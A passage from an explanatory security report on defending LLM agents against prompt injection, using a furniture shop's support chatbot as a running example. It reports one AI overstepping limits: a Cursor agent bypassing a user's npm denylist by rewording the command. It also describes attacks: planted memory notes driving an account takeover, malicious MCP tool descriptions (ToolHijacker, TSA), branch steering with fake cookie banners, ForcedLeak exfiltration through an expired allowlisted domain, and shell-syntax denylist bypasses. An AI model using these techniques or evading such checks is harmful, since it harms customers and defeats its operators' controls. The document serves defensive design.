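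The second case study is a furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot, which answers questions and can also file returns or cancel orders. Its developers draw up an allowlist of requests that an honest customer might make. The software converts each incoming message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of the listed requests. If one is similar enough, the software carries out that listed request and sends back the result. It refuses messages that resemble nothing on the list, including honest requests that the developers did not foresee.

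An attacker may still be able to word a message so that it matches the wrong entry. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this, presumably because every listed request is safe to execute. That is a reasonable assumption for a simpler chatbot they describe, which can only fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the settings page for passwords or payment details. The assumption is much less safe for a shop whose agent can make refunds and change the email address on an account. The shop could replace the address change with a link to the settings page, which would prevent an attacker from taking over an account this way. But a customer locked out of both the account and the old mailbox would then need help from a person.

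In response to the objection that a fixed list is too restrictive, Bhattarai and Vu argue that every useful deployment limits its agent somehow, and that developers can add any legitimate action to the list, so they only have to exclude unbounded, free-form execution. This argument is persuasive for an agent that sorts issues or one at a support desk, where the same few requests come up every day, but not for a coding agent such as Codex, because people use it to write and run new code.

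There is little published data on pure action selectors, and the closest measurements are of other designs that restrict how an agent works. *AgentSys* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini. Two designs with rigid execution paths, IsolateGPT and CaMeL, stopped every attack but cut performance on ordinary tasks to less than half that of an undefended agent. The paper proposes a more flexible competitor, so its comparison deserves some caution. *SPA* (2026) tested agents that fix their plan first. Attackers reached their goal in at most 0.4% of attempts, and the most useful configuration completed 53% of tasks. Adding checks on how information could flow between tools stopped the remaining successful attacks but reduced completed tasks to 29%.

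AgentDojo's tasks are more varied than a support desk's, so a well-chosen list might reduce the usefulness of the shop's agent less. Either way, a low attack success rate means little without a measure of usefulness. Dongol (2026) notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that software that refuses every action is secure by his formal definition, so developers must check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

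### Why immunity depends on what the model reads

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues claim that an agent is immune to prompt injection when it receives no feedback from its actions. Such an agent translates a request into one or more predefined tool calls and never sees what the tools return, so no hostile web page or email can enter its prompt and influence its choice. Willison, discussing their paper in June 2025, notes that the agent can therefore trigger a tool but cannot read an email or a web page and act on what it finds.

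The shop's agent does not meet that condition. Even with its tools reduced to six fixed actions, it still reads emails from strangers, order details and notes from its memory. The gate blocks any other action, but it can't ensure that the agent picks the right one of the six, because the attacker's text is still in the prompt when the model selects. The gate would have run both steps of the account takeover, since both are in its table.

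Giving a model a defined set of tools does not stop injected text from influencing how it uses them. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with ordinary tools, running 500 attacks against each model in each of two modes. The attacks succeeded on average 90.55% of the time when the agent worked step by step and 79.05% when it made a plan first. These attacks were carefully crafted, and the results do not show how many would have worked if the agents had been limited to actions without arguments.

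Attackers also need text that looks like a command less than they used to. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. The note in the shop's memory is an example, since it only gives a reason to choose two actions on the list.

To get closer to the immunity that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the shop would have to keep emails, tool results and stored notes away from the model that selects actions. A separate model without tools could read each email and return one category from a fixed set, such as "broken item" or "cannot log in", and the selecting model would see only that category. An attacker could still get a hostile email put in the wrong category, but could do the same with an ordinary email that tells a false story.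 The shop would still have to make sure that a stranger with a false story could not do serious harm with the actions available for that category.

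## How the choice among permitted actions can still be steered

The attacker who took over the customer's account used only actions on the shop's list. Anyone who can influence which permitted actions an agent selects, or the details it fills in, can still do serious damage. Researchers have measured how often such attacks succeed, and their main proposal is to choose the agent's actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written.

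### Four ways to do harm with permitted actions

Injected text can make the agent choose the wrong action. Suppose a customer asks to return a broken kettle, and the agent reads a planted note with the false claim that the shop refunds kettles without asking for them back. The agent refunds her card instead of opening a return. The gate allows the refund because the order is genuine and refunds are on the list.

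The agent can also choose the right action but give it the wrong argument. *SPA* describes a case in which the agent follows exactly the steps the user intended but transfers money to the attacker's bank account. A false account number on an invoice is enough to cause this, even without an instruction to the model, because the agent was already going to copy the number from the invoice.

Some actions do harm only in combination, as in the account takeover, where the agent changed the email address and then sent a password-reset link. The reset action takes no argument, so a gate that validates arguments has nothing to check. In the opposite order, the same two actions would have sent the link to the real customer. A gate that examines one action at a time can't distinguish these cases unless it records what the agent has already done.

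Finally, injected text can keep the agent from acting. A note claiming that the manufacturer will contact everyone with a broken kettle might lead the agent to write a polite reply and stop there. The gate can't prevent this because the agent never proposes an action for it to check. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences and found none that protected an agent's availability, meaning its ability to keep doing its work. Other researchers had already shown that injected text can trap an agent in an endless loop.

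Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark called AgentPI and ran eight defences on it, using GPT-4o-mini. Two of the stronger defences, MELON and Progent, check the agent's tool calls, and they stopped almost all attacks that switched the tool. They made little difference when the attacker altered an argument, planted a false fact that changed the outcome of an if-then instruction, or corrupted a comparison such as finding the lowest price. In those cases the agent still calls a permitted tool, so the call passes the check. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and a newer one might resist more of these attacks, but the checks would still not detect them.

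More recent models vary widely in how often prompt injection succeeds against them. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trained a small model to write text that makes an agent call a particular tool with particular arguments, such as an email addressed to the attacker. They tested it on AgentDojo, where agents can use only the tools that the benchmark provides. With up to 260 tries per case, the attack succeeded 58% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% on GPT-5-nano. The best handwritten attacks succeeded 24% and 2% of the time, respectively.

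With GPT-5-nano, the agent also completed the user's task in 90% of the attacked cases, compared with 80% without an attack. The training had rewarded text that left the user's task intact, which helps explain the increase. A user who only checks whether the task was completed would not notice the attack.

### Planted tool descriptions

A model chooses among tools by reading their names and descriptions, so whoever writes a description can influence the choice. The shop's developers write all six of their tool descriptions. But many agents use tools that other people publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and the publishers' descriptions go into the prompt.

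Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested what one malicious tool description can do in a large library of tools in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. In their agent, a retriever finds the five descriptions closest in meaning to the user's request, and a model then picks one of the five. The model may reply only with the name of a tool on the list, which makes this a very strict select-don't-synthesise boundary.

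The attacker in this study can publish a tool but cannot see the library, the retriever, the model or the users' requests. Their attack, ToolHijacker, therefore relies on stand-ins for all of these. It builds the description from two parts:

- One part describes the tool in terms close to likely requests, so that the retriever includes it in the five.
- The other part persuades the model to pick it. One version of the attack has a language model write many variants, tries them on a stand-in model and keeps those that it picks most often. Another version uses the stand-in model's gradients, which show how small changes to the text would affect its choice.

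Shi and colleagues tested the attack on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. They used two libraries, MetaTool with 199 genuine tools and ToolBench with 9,650. For each library they chose seven tasks and wrote 100 requests per task. The gradient-free version of the attack made the models pick the malicious tool in 83% to nearly 100% of MetaTool requests and 78% to 93% of ToolBench requests. For GPT-4o the rates were 96% and 85%. The lowest rate for either version was 70%, on Claude 3 Haiku.

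These rates are higher than a malicious tool that fits the request would reach by chance. In a test on one task, removing the persuasive text cut GPT-4o's selection of the tool from 99% of requests to 5%, even though the retriever still found the tool every time. The method builds on JudgeDeceiver, a 2024 attack in which a string added to one answer made a model acting as a judge prefer that answer to the others.

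None of the five defences tested worked well. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions in data, but the attack still succeeded in 87% to nearly 100% of cases. The other three try to detect malicious descriptions and were tested on 28 of them, seven for each version of the attack in each library. The detector that checks whether a model can still follow a simple instruction when the suspect text comes after it found none. Another, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, found one, and a variant that examines short stretches of text found six.

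Later work suggests that these detectors were a poor choice. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, found that ToolHijacker's descriptions often contain blunt instructions to always select the tool. When they simply asked a language model to look for malicious descriptions, it flagged 85% of ToolHijacker's. They then built an attack called TSA that avoids such instructions. It rewrites a genuine tool's description over many rounds, looking for text that reads naturally and gets the stand-in model to select the tool. The same detector flagged none of TSA's descriptions, and the four others they tried each flagged at most about 4%. People who ranked descriptions by how suspicious they seemed placed TSA's almost level with the genuine ones.

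They tried both attacks on models that had played no part in writing the descriptions:

| Model choosing the tool | ToolHijacker | TSA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81%, 89% | 92%, 90% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72%, 62% | 75%, 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72%, 66% | 79%, 78% |
| Qwen-Coder2.5-32B | 43%, 58% | 91%, 74% |

*Share of requests in which the model chose the malicious tool, from Dai and colleagues, rounded. The first figure in each cell is for TSABench, a set of tools collected from real MCP platforms, and the second is for MetaTool.*

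A model choosing at random between a genuine tool and an equally good copy would pick the copy half the time, so these figures should be compared with about 50%. ToolHijacker's result on Qwen-Coder is therefore unimpressive, and *ToolFlood* (2026) notes that such attacks can become less effective when the stand-in model differs from the target. TSA's results are harder to dismiss, because it succeeded in 76% of cases in a further test with three suitable genuine tools, where random choice would pick the malicious tool 25% of the time. GPT-5 was the model most susceptible to TSA on both sets of tools, so greater capability did not protect against the attack in these tests.

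A tool's description can also influence the arguments an agent passes to the tool. The attack in *ContextLeak* (2026) presents certain information as essential for the tool to work correctly, so the agent includes it in the call and the tool's owner receives it. Developers can avoid these attacks by writing the descriptions themselves. If they have to use other people's tools, reviewing each description once is not enough, because an MCP server can change its description after the agent has approved it, as Shi and colleagues point out.

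### Planning before reading

An agent can guard against hostile text influencing its choice of actions by choosing them before it reads the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the plan-then-execute pattern. It is less strict than their action-selector pattern because the agent may use what its tools return, although it may not use those results to decide what to do next.

1. The model reads the user's request and the definitions of the tools, and writes a plan listing the calls it will make.
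2. The software stores the plan. Nothing the agent reads later can add to it.
3. The software makes the calls in order. Where the plan leaves a blank, such as the text of an email, a model fills it in using the results so far.

Their example is an assistant that can read and write a user's email and calendar. The user tells it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two steps: read today's calendar, then send an email to john.doe@company.com with the body still blank.

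Suppose an outsider sends the user a meeting invitation whose description contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to another address. An ordinary agent might follow it. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant reads the description only after the plan is fixed, so the injection cannot add a step that forwards the inbox. It also cannot change the recipient, because the planner took John Doe's address from a trusted source and wrote it into the plan.

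But a model writes the body of the email from the calendar entries, including the hostile one, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that the injection could alter the body in any way. John Doe might receive, from the user's own account, a false schedule, an insult or a link to a fake login page.

Security researchers call this the difference between control flow and data flow. Control flow is which calls the agent makes, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is how values reach those calls and conditions. A fixed plan protects the control flow, but the email's body is part of the data flow. Dongol makes the same division in his formal account of plan-then-execute agents, where an injection succeeds either by causing a call outside the plan or by corrupting a value the plan uses.

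A fixed plan also offers some protection against prompt injections that would make the agent skip an action. The software runs every step, so a note about the manufacturer could not stop it from opening a return that was already in the plan.

All of this depends on what the planner reads. *SPA* points out that tool descriptions normally go into the planner's prompt, so a planted description can distort the plan. Stored memories are just as dangerous. If the shop's software gave the planner the attacker's note about updating addresses, the model could plan both steps of the account takeover, and the software would then carry them out.

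### Keeping hostile text in a separate model

The same model can both plan and fill in the plan's missing details, but several designs give untrusted text to a separate model. In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

The two models cooperate through symbolic variables, which are names that stand for values. Suppose a customer writes to the shop with a new email address. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the address in the email. Ordinary software, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the orchestrator, stores the result as $ADDRESS. The privileged model sees only this name. It proposes changing the address on the account to $ADDRESS, and the orchestrator inserts the real value just before the call.

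Using a variable protects the privileged model, which plans the actions, because it never reads the customer's email, even if an injection there takes over the quarantined model. But if an attacker sent the email, $ADDRESS contains the attacker's address, and the privileged model will put it on the account without having seen it, so the argument still needs a separate check.

The code-then-execute pattern takes this further by having the model write a short program. For the schedule, the program would read the calendar, pass the entries to a model without tools for formatting, and then email the result to John Doe. CaMeL works this way. A program can also contain loops and conditions, so it can handle tasks that a simple list of calls cannot. The text of the email is still as exposed to prompt injection as before.

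The developer can also protect the data by restricting what the quarantined model may return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call one version of this the map-reduce pattern, after a method for splitting large computations. Their example is an agent that finds this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. In the "map" step, a separate copy of the model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. In the "reduce" step, the agent gathers the files marked as invoices and sends the email.

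A yes-or-no answer can't contain a command or an email address. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly marked as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by making it look like one. The copies could instead return a number or a category from a fixed set, as long as ordinary software rejects anything else before it reaches the next step.

The restriction works only where a short answer is enough. A calendar can't be summarised as a yes or no, so an assistant that sends schedules has to let some free text through.

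### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The usual objection to planning first is that an agent often can't know what to do until it has gathered some information. *ActGuard* (2026) points out that an initial plan can diverge from the task because later actions depend on feedback the agent has not yet received. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not handle tasks in which the agent is supposed to act on what it finds.

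The objection covers several situations, and planning ahead copes with most of them. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, divide tasks for agents that use websites into three groups:

- "Safe" tasks need only ordinary code once the agent has read the page. To put the highest-rated headphones under $200 in a basket, a program can sort the products by rating and add the top one.
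- "Safe with Influence" tasks need a model to interpret text, such as a set of product reviews, but the steps don't change.
- "Replan-Needed" tasks take their steps from the text itself. An example is a request to read incoming emails and do whatever they ask.

Only "Replan-Needed" tasks are incompatible with a fixed plan. An earlier analysis cited by Chow and colleagues found none in WebArena, a widely used set of web tasks. It classed 81% of the tasks as "Safe" and 19% as "Safe with Influence".

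That result probably overstates how well the approach works. Wang and colleagues complain that most benchmarks consist of tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, which favours defences that ignore everything else. People also ask coding agents to follow the instructions in a project's README file, and no planner can list those steps without reading the file. Still, following such instructions is only one of the five kinds of dependence in AgentPI. A program written in advance can handle the other four, which are calling a tool that the user has named, copying a value, following an if-then instruction and making a calculation.

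Planning first does not always make an agent less useful. Chow and colleagues built an agent called Baya that writes a Python program before it visits the live website. If the program fails, the model may repair it using limited error information, but it never sees the page's content. On 581 WebArena tasks, Baya completed 78%, compared with 67% for an ordinary agent with both a browser and the sites' programming interfaces, and 55% for one with only a browser. On WASP, a set of injection attacks against web agents, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16% and 25.5% succeeded against the two ordinary agents.

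This result is much better than the heavy losses that rigid plans caused on AgentDojo, but Baya relied on a documented list of operations for each website, which the researchers had prepared by hand. Most agents lack such a list, and without it the model could not have planned. Baya was also slow, taking about 327 seconds per task compared with 87 for the ordinary agent with both interfaces.

Planning is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking, because the planner can't predict what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise, such as a cookie banner covering the page. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks the agent never used. On OSWorld,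 a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

Other designs let the agent choose step by step but compare its choices with a set of expected actions or tools. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses an isolated planner that sees only the user's request and the tool definitions. The planner produces a set of expected actions, and the software checks each action the agent proposes against that set. *ActGuard* has the agent predict, at each step, which tools it might need next. This adapts better to surprises, but the agent makes the prediction after reading everything received so far, so an injection could distort both the prediction and the action. *ActGuard* uses the prediction as evidence for an audit and does not refuse every tool outside it.

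### Steering between planned branches

When a plan contains branches, an attacker can supply false information that makes the agent take a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

The demonstration used cookie banners. Because so many websites show them, the plan will almost certainly include a step to find and click one. The attacker buys an advertisement designed to look like a cookie banner. The quarantined model mistakes the advertisement for a banner and returns its coordinates, the software clicks there as planned, and the attacker's website opens. The advertisement contains no command for the planner, and every call the agent makes is in the plan.

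The same thing can happen when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a parent agent that plans to send another agent one of two requests, depending on what a tool returns. Untrusted data can determine which request the parent sends, but cannot make it send one that is not in its plan.

The harm from steering depends on what the branches allow the agent to do. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to medical doses. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against a dual-model agent with GPT-5 as its planner. Separating the models does very little by itself against an attacker who aims to corrupt values rather than add steps.

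The proposed remedy, COBRA, has the planner attach limits to every branch of the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. A branch that makes a payment might allow only one website, one operation and one recipient. When the agent tries to send a web request or call an MCP tool, ordinary software checks the request against the current branch's limits. If the plan needs a sensitive value that the user has not given and no approved source can establish, COBRA asks the user for it before the plan runs. To guard against MCP servers that later alter their tool descriptions, COBRA also stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved description and stops if the description changes.

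COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark and kept 97% of the dual-model agent's performance on ordinary tasks. The perfect score is partly due to how Zingrillo and colleagues defined a successful attack, which excluded harmful actions within the limits in force at that point. They also assumed that the attacker could not see the plan or adapt to it. The result is good evidence that the software enforces its limits, but weaker evidence that a planner will always write the right ones.

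Even a well-chosen limit leaves some room for manipulation. Chow and colleagues explicitly exclude "outcome manipulation" from what Baya prevents. In their example, a seller's product page persuades the agent to buy a counterfeit. The agent makes a purchase, as the user asked, but buys the wrong product.

### When the person asking is the attacker

All of these designs treat the user's request as trustworthy, but at a support desk the request comes from a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that plan-then-execute does not stop an injection in the user's prompt. If an attacker asks the shop to replace the address on an account and then send a reset link, a planner that accepts the request as genuine will include both steps in its plan.

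"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes a partial defense called the context-minimization pattern, in which the software removes text from the prompt once the agent no longer needs it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The agent turns the request into a database search, and the software deletes the customer's message before the model writes the quote. The message can't influence the price in the reply, but it has already influenced the search.

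A support desk gets few kinds of request, so its developers could write a plan for each category of email and use a quarantined model only to sort the emails. The plan for "cannot log in" would only send a reset link to the address on file, and neither the email nor the planted note could add a change of address to it.

The attacker could still send two emails. The first asks the shop to update the customer's email address, and the second, sent an hour later, reports trouble logging in. If the shop accepts the new address without confirming it with the customer, each email triggers a plan that fits its request, and the reset link goes to the attacker. To stop the second step, the software would have to keep a record of the recent address change and refuse to send the link.

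## Refusing blocked actions

The software refuses whatever is on a blocklist and permits everything else. The shop's table of six actions is an allowlist, so the software permits only those six. The developers can add a blocklist to rule out particular uses of them, such as sending a reset link soon after an address change.

Neither list requires the software to judge whether a message is an attack, which detectors that scan incoming text must do. As an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly explains, this helps because an attacker can disguise an instruction in endless ways, but whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer.

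### Before or after the model chooses

Software can block an action by leaving it out of the options it gives the model or by refusing it when the model attempts it. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, does both. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule that consists only of a tool's name removes that tool from the model's context. Denying "Bash", for example, removes the tool for running shell commands. A narrower rule such as "Bash(rm *)", which covers a command for deleting files, leaves the tool available, but Claude Code refuses matching commands when the model attempts them.

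A model is less likely to propose an action that its prompt doesn't describe. The gate should still refuse a blocked action, because the model may have seen the action earlier in the conversation or read its name in an email.

Removing an action from the agent's list blocks every use of it. To refuse a $5,000 refund but permit a $20 one, the software has to check the amount after the model has filled it in. Refusing the action at that point also leaves a record, which may be the first sign of an attack. But an agent that keeps working after a refusal may try to get the same result another way, so a rule that matches only one way of getting that result may not prevent it.

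### Names, text, arguments and effects

| What the rule matches | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The action's name | No shell commands | Another tool that can do the same thing |
| The text of a command | No command that begins with "git push" | The same operation written differently |
| Parsed arguments | No refund above $100 | Several smaller refunds |
| The effect | No write outside the project folder | Damage inside the folder |

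Blocking an action by tool name works if only one tool can perform it. In Cowork, another Anthropic product, the agent runs shell commands through a tool that isn't called Bash, so Claude Code applies a ban on the whole Bash tool to that tool too. Anthropic also warns that restricting Claude Code's web-fetching tool doesn't keep the agent off the network if it can still run shell commands, because ordinary shell programs can open web addresses.

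Matching on text is less reliable. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a user of version 1.2.1 of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes blocking npm because the agent kept starting a server. The agent then started it anyway, using a command that set a variable before calling npm. No attacker was involved, and the blocklist failed only because it didn't match the command in that form.

Claude Code handles that case. Its deny rules ignore variables set at the start of a command, and it splits joined commands to check each part. But Anthropic says that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule against "git push", which uploads code, doesn't block a push with an option between the two words.

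Adding more patterns can't fully solve this, because a shell is a programming language. A command can store part of its text in a variable, start another program, or run a script whose contents appear nowhere in the command. The same effect can therefore be written in unlimited ways, and an attacker needs only one that the blocklist misses.

Parsed arguments avoid much of this difficulty. O'Reilly describes an agent that approves invoices. The gate receives the vendor and the amount as separate values, refuses anything over $50,000, and requires a person's approval above $10,000. It would refuse a $1.2 million invoice however persuasive the text behind it was. This works only if the action arrives as a structured call. If it arrived as a sentence, another model would have to interpret it, and an attacker could fool that model too.

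Even with structured calls, one value can have several names. Claude Code compares a rule with the exact value the model sent, so a ban on helper agents that use "opus", a model's short name, doesn't match a request that gives its full identifier. Developers can avoid this by converting values to a standard form before comparing them.

A rule about a command's effects applies however the command is written. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. If a command tries to write outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks the write, even if it comes from a program started by a script that the command ran. Anthropic considers this protection strong enough to let sandboxed commands normally run without the user's approval, even if the user has set a general rule to ask before shell commands.

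The sandbox also has gaps. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, updated in August 2026, it doesn't govern Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, and users can give sandboxed commands wider read access. An operating system also recognises only certain kinds of effect, such as a write to a folder, and can't tell whether that write is a careful correction or sabotage.

### Blocking over a closed list and over a shell

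Blocking works far better for the shop's agent than for a coding agent. Only one of the shop's six functions refunds a card, so banning that function stops the agent from refunding cards, and an attacker cannot get around the ban by rephrasing a command.

If an agent has a fixed list of six actions, blocking refunds has the same result as permitting only the other five. The two approaches differ when the developers add a seventh action, such as issuing store credit. An allowlist blocks the new action until someone adds it, while a blocklist permits it immediately, even if the developers blocked refunds to stop the agent from giving away money.

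A shell permits a practically unlimited number of commands, so a blocklist is incomplete from the start. In auto-run mode, Cursor's agent ran commands without asking unless they were on the user's denylist (another name for a blocklist). On 21 July 2025, Naamneh and Gold (2025) criticised this protection in *The Denylist Delusion*, written for the security company Backslash. According to Information Security Buzz, they had found at least four ways for a compromised agent to run forbidden commands, and Cursor acknowledged the problem and confirmed it would retire the denylist in version 1.3. Backslash says in a later post that Cursor removed the feature completely.

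Cursor's users could also choose an allowlist, but it had a similar flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government-backed vulnerability database, describes how an attacker could use shell syntax to run commands outside the allowlist in versions before 1.3. The attacker could trigger this through an indirect prompt injection. An allowlist is safer than a blocklist in principle, but with either one, software that parses a command incorrectly can wrongly permit it.

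### Refusing by default

The standard argument for allowlists rests on the principle of "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for protecting stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think carefully about some of the things they need to protect, and it is safer if nobody can reach those without permission. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

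If the shop's developers left returns off the allowlist, customers with broken kettles would complain within a day. Nobody would complain about an action missing from a blocklist, and the developers might learn of the omission only after an attacker had exploited it.

Claude Code applies similar reasoning when a command or file path is ambiguous. If a command joins several parts, Claude Code runs it without asking only if it can permit every part, and refuses it if any part is forbidden. If a path is a link to another file, an allow rule applies only if it covers both the link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it covers either. Claude Code also asks the user about any command that is too complicated for it to analyse or longer than 10,000 characters.

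### How coding agents order their rules

Users of Claude Code can write deny, ask and allow rules. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules and finally the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies all commands for Amazon's cloud services but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses to list the files. This is inflexible, but anyone reading the deny rules doesn't have to search the allow rules for exceptions.

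When no rule matches, the result depends on the mode the user has chosen. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before running most shell commands, but runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. Another mode refuses whatever Claude Code would otherwise ask about, which is closest to what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

Ask rules, which require the user's approval before an action runs, depend on the user's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so requiring approval too often can do little more than delay those actions.

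Developers can also add hooks, which are scripts that inspect each proposed action. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents, a hook can refuse an action, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule. However, an add-on called a mod can approve an action that a deny rule refuses if the user has installed the mod, the computer has no settings managed by an organisation, and the user isn't logged in with a Team or Enterprise account.

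The author of a rule can matter as much as its type. According to its documentation, Docker's agent software gives custom rules priority over the general safety mode, but the mode the user has chosen overrides "ask" rules written by the agent's author. Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules in a project's settings file immediately because they can only restrict the agent, but it normally applies allow rules only after the user has agreed to trust the folder. Otherwise an attacker could publish a project whose settings allowed the agent to do harm.

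### An allowlist with an expired domain

Refusing by default doesn't help if an entry on the allowlist is no longer safe. Noma Labs demonstrated this in 2025 with ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. Nytro (2025) reposted the Noma Labs report on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*.

The researchers put instructions in the 42,000-character description field of a web form for sales enquiries. Salesforce's software stored the text, which had no effect until an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry. The agent then followed the instructions as well as the employee's request. It looked up the email addresses of other sales contacts and added an image to its answer, with the email addresses in the image's URL. Loading the image sent them to the researchers' server.

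Salesforce's allowlist should have prevented this by limiting the domains from which the page could load images, but one listed domain, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired. Noma's researchers bought it for $5, which made their server a trusted destination.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. According to Willison's post *ForcedLeak*, Salesforce corrected the list of image domains and introduced Trusted URLs, a mechanism to stop agents from creating links to untrusted domains. Salesforce confirmed in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that the services behind Agentforce would enforce a Trusted URL allowlist.

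That allowlist took effect on 8 September. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or face disruption. Administrators therefore notice a missing domain because something stops working, as Saltzer and Schroeder predicted, but an expired domain can stay on the list for years because it causes no disruption. Companies need to check regularly that each domain on their allowlists still belongs to the person or organisation they meant to trust.

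An email address can also become stale, even if the customer once confirmed it. If the customer used a work address and has since left the job, the former employer may control the mailbox.

### Why an incomplete blocklist can still be useful

A blocklist of command patterns can't cover everything, so it shouldn't be relied on to stop an attacker who controls a shell. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from features that only prevent mistakes, and thought it wrong to claim that such features provide security. The npm user's list could only prevent mistakes, but it could still have been useful for its original purpose of stopping the agent from starting a server at inconvenient moments.

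But a blocklist that omits many harmful actions can still block one of them completely. If a single function issues all of the shop's refunds, a rule in that function against refunds above $500 covers every such refund. The rule is worth keeping even though it does nothing about stolen accounts. Such absolute bans are most useful for actions that are hard to reverse, and O'Reilly suggests finding these actions by asking what would happen if each action ran when it shouldn't.

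Banning some sensitive actions completely would make the agent useless, so a company may require approval for them instead. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record two such changes, both intended to reduce the risk from prompt injection. On 14 August 2025, Salesforce announced that Agentforce would require a person's confirmation before updating a customer's contact details, and on 25 August it announced the same for resetting passwords and cancelling orders. At the shop, confirmation would prevent the account takeover only if it came from an employee or the real customer, because an attacker would confirm their own request.

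A company can also usually block a connection faster than it can design and introduce a new safeguard. On 27 August 2025, after identifying a security incident, Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift, an app made by Salesloft. The next day it disabled all other connections to Salesloft's products as a precaution. It didn't need to know exactly which requests were harmful first. The cases aren't directly comparable, but 42 days passed between Noma's report of ForcedLeak and the enforcement of Trusted URLs. In Claude Code, a deny rule added while the agent is working takes effect from its next tool call.

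Finally, an organisation can use a blocklist to set limits that its members cannot remove. Claude Code refuses an action if any settings file denies it, even if another file allows it. An administrator can put a deny rule in managed settings, which users' own settings and command-line options cannot override. The University of Vermont recommends this for files that Claude should never touch. Allow rules can't set such limits because they only add permissions and can't remove those granted elsewhere.

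### Blocking a reset link after an address change

The shop can use a blocklist to prevent the account takeover without giving up either of the two actions involved. The rule would work like this:

1. Whenever the email address on an account changes, the software saves the time in the account's database record. It does this whether the agent, an employee or the customer made the change.
2. When the agent proposes a reset link, the gate looks up that time.
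3. If the address changed less than seven days ago, the gate refuses to send the link and passes the case to a person.

The time must be stored outside the agent's memory, because a note planted in that memory could contradict it. It must also remain available after the session ends, because the two requests can arrive in separate emails.

The shop loses little flexibility under this rule. Ignoring arguments, the six actions can form 216 three-step sequences, and the rule blocks at most the 16 in which a reset link follows an address change. That leaves at least 200, whereas removing the reset action altogether would leave 5³ = 125. The rule is also easy to write because only one function changes the address. If the agent could run shell commands on the shop's database, the software would first have to recognise every command that might change an address.

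An attacker could wait eight days and then ask for the link. The shop should therefore notify the old address of any change, so that the customer has a week to object. The attacker could also tell the same false story to the employee who receives the case, so employees need a way to check who is asking before they send a link themselves.

The rule also doesn't prevent the address change. During the week, the attacker may receive the customer's order confirmations, and a real customer who forgets the password can't reset it without help. The shop could instead refuse any address change that the customer hasn't confirmed from the old mailbox. Customers who have lost access to that mailbox could be referred to a person.

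Both rules restrict honest customers too, because they apply to every request. The seven-day rule applies whether a customer changed the address while logged in or a stranger asked for the change by email. To treat those cases differently, the gate would need a reliable record of where each request came from.

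## Recording how far each piece of text can be trusted

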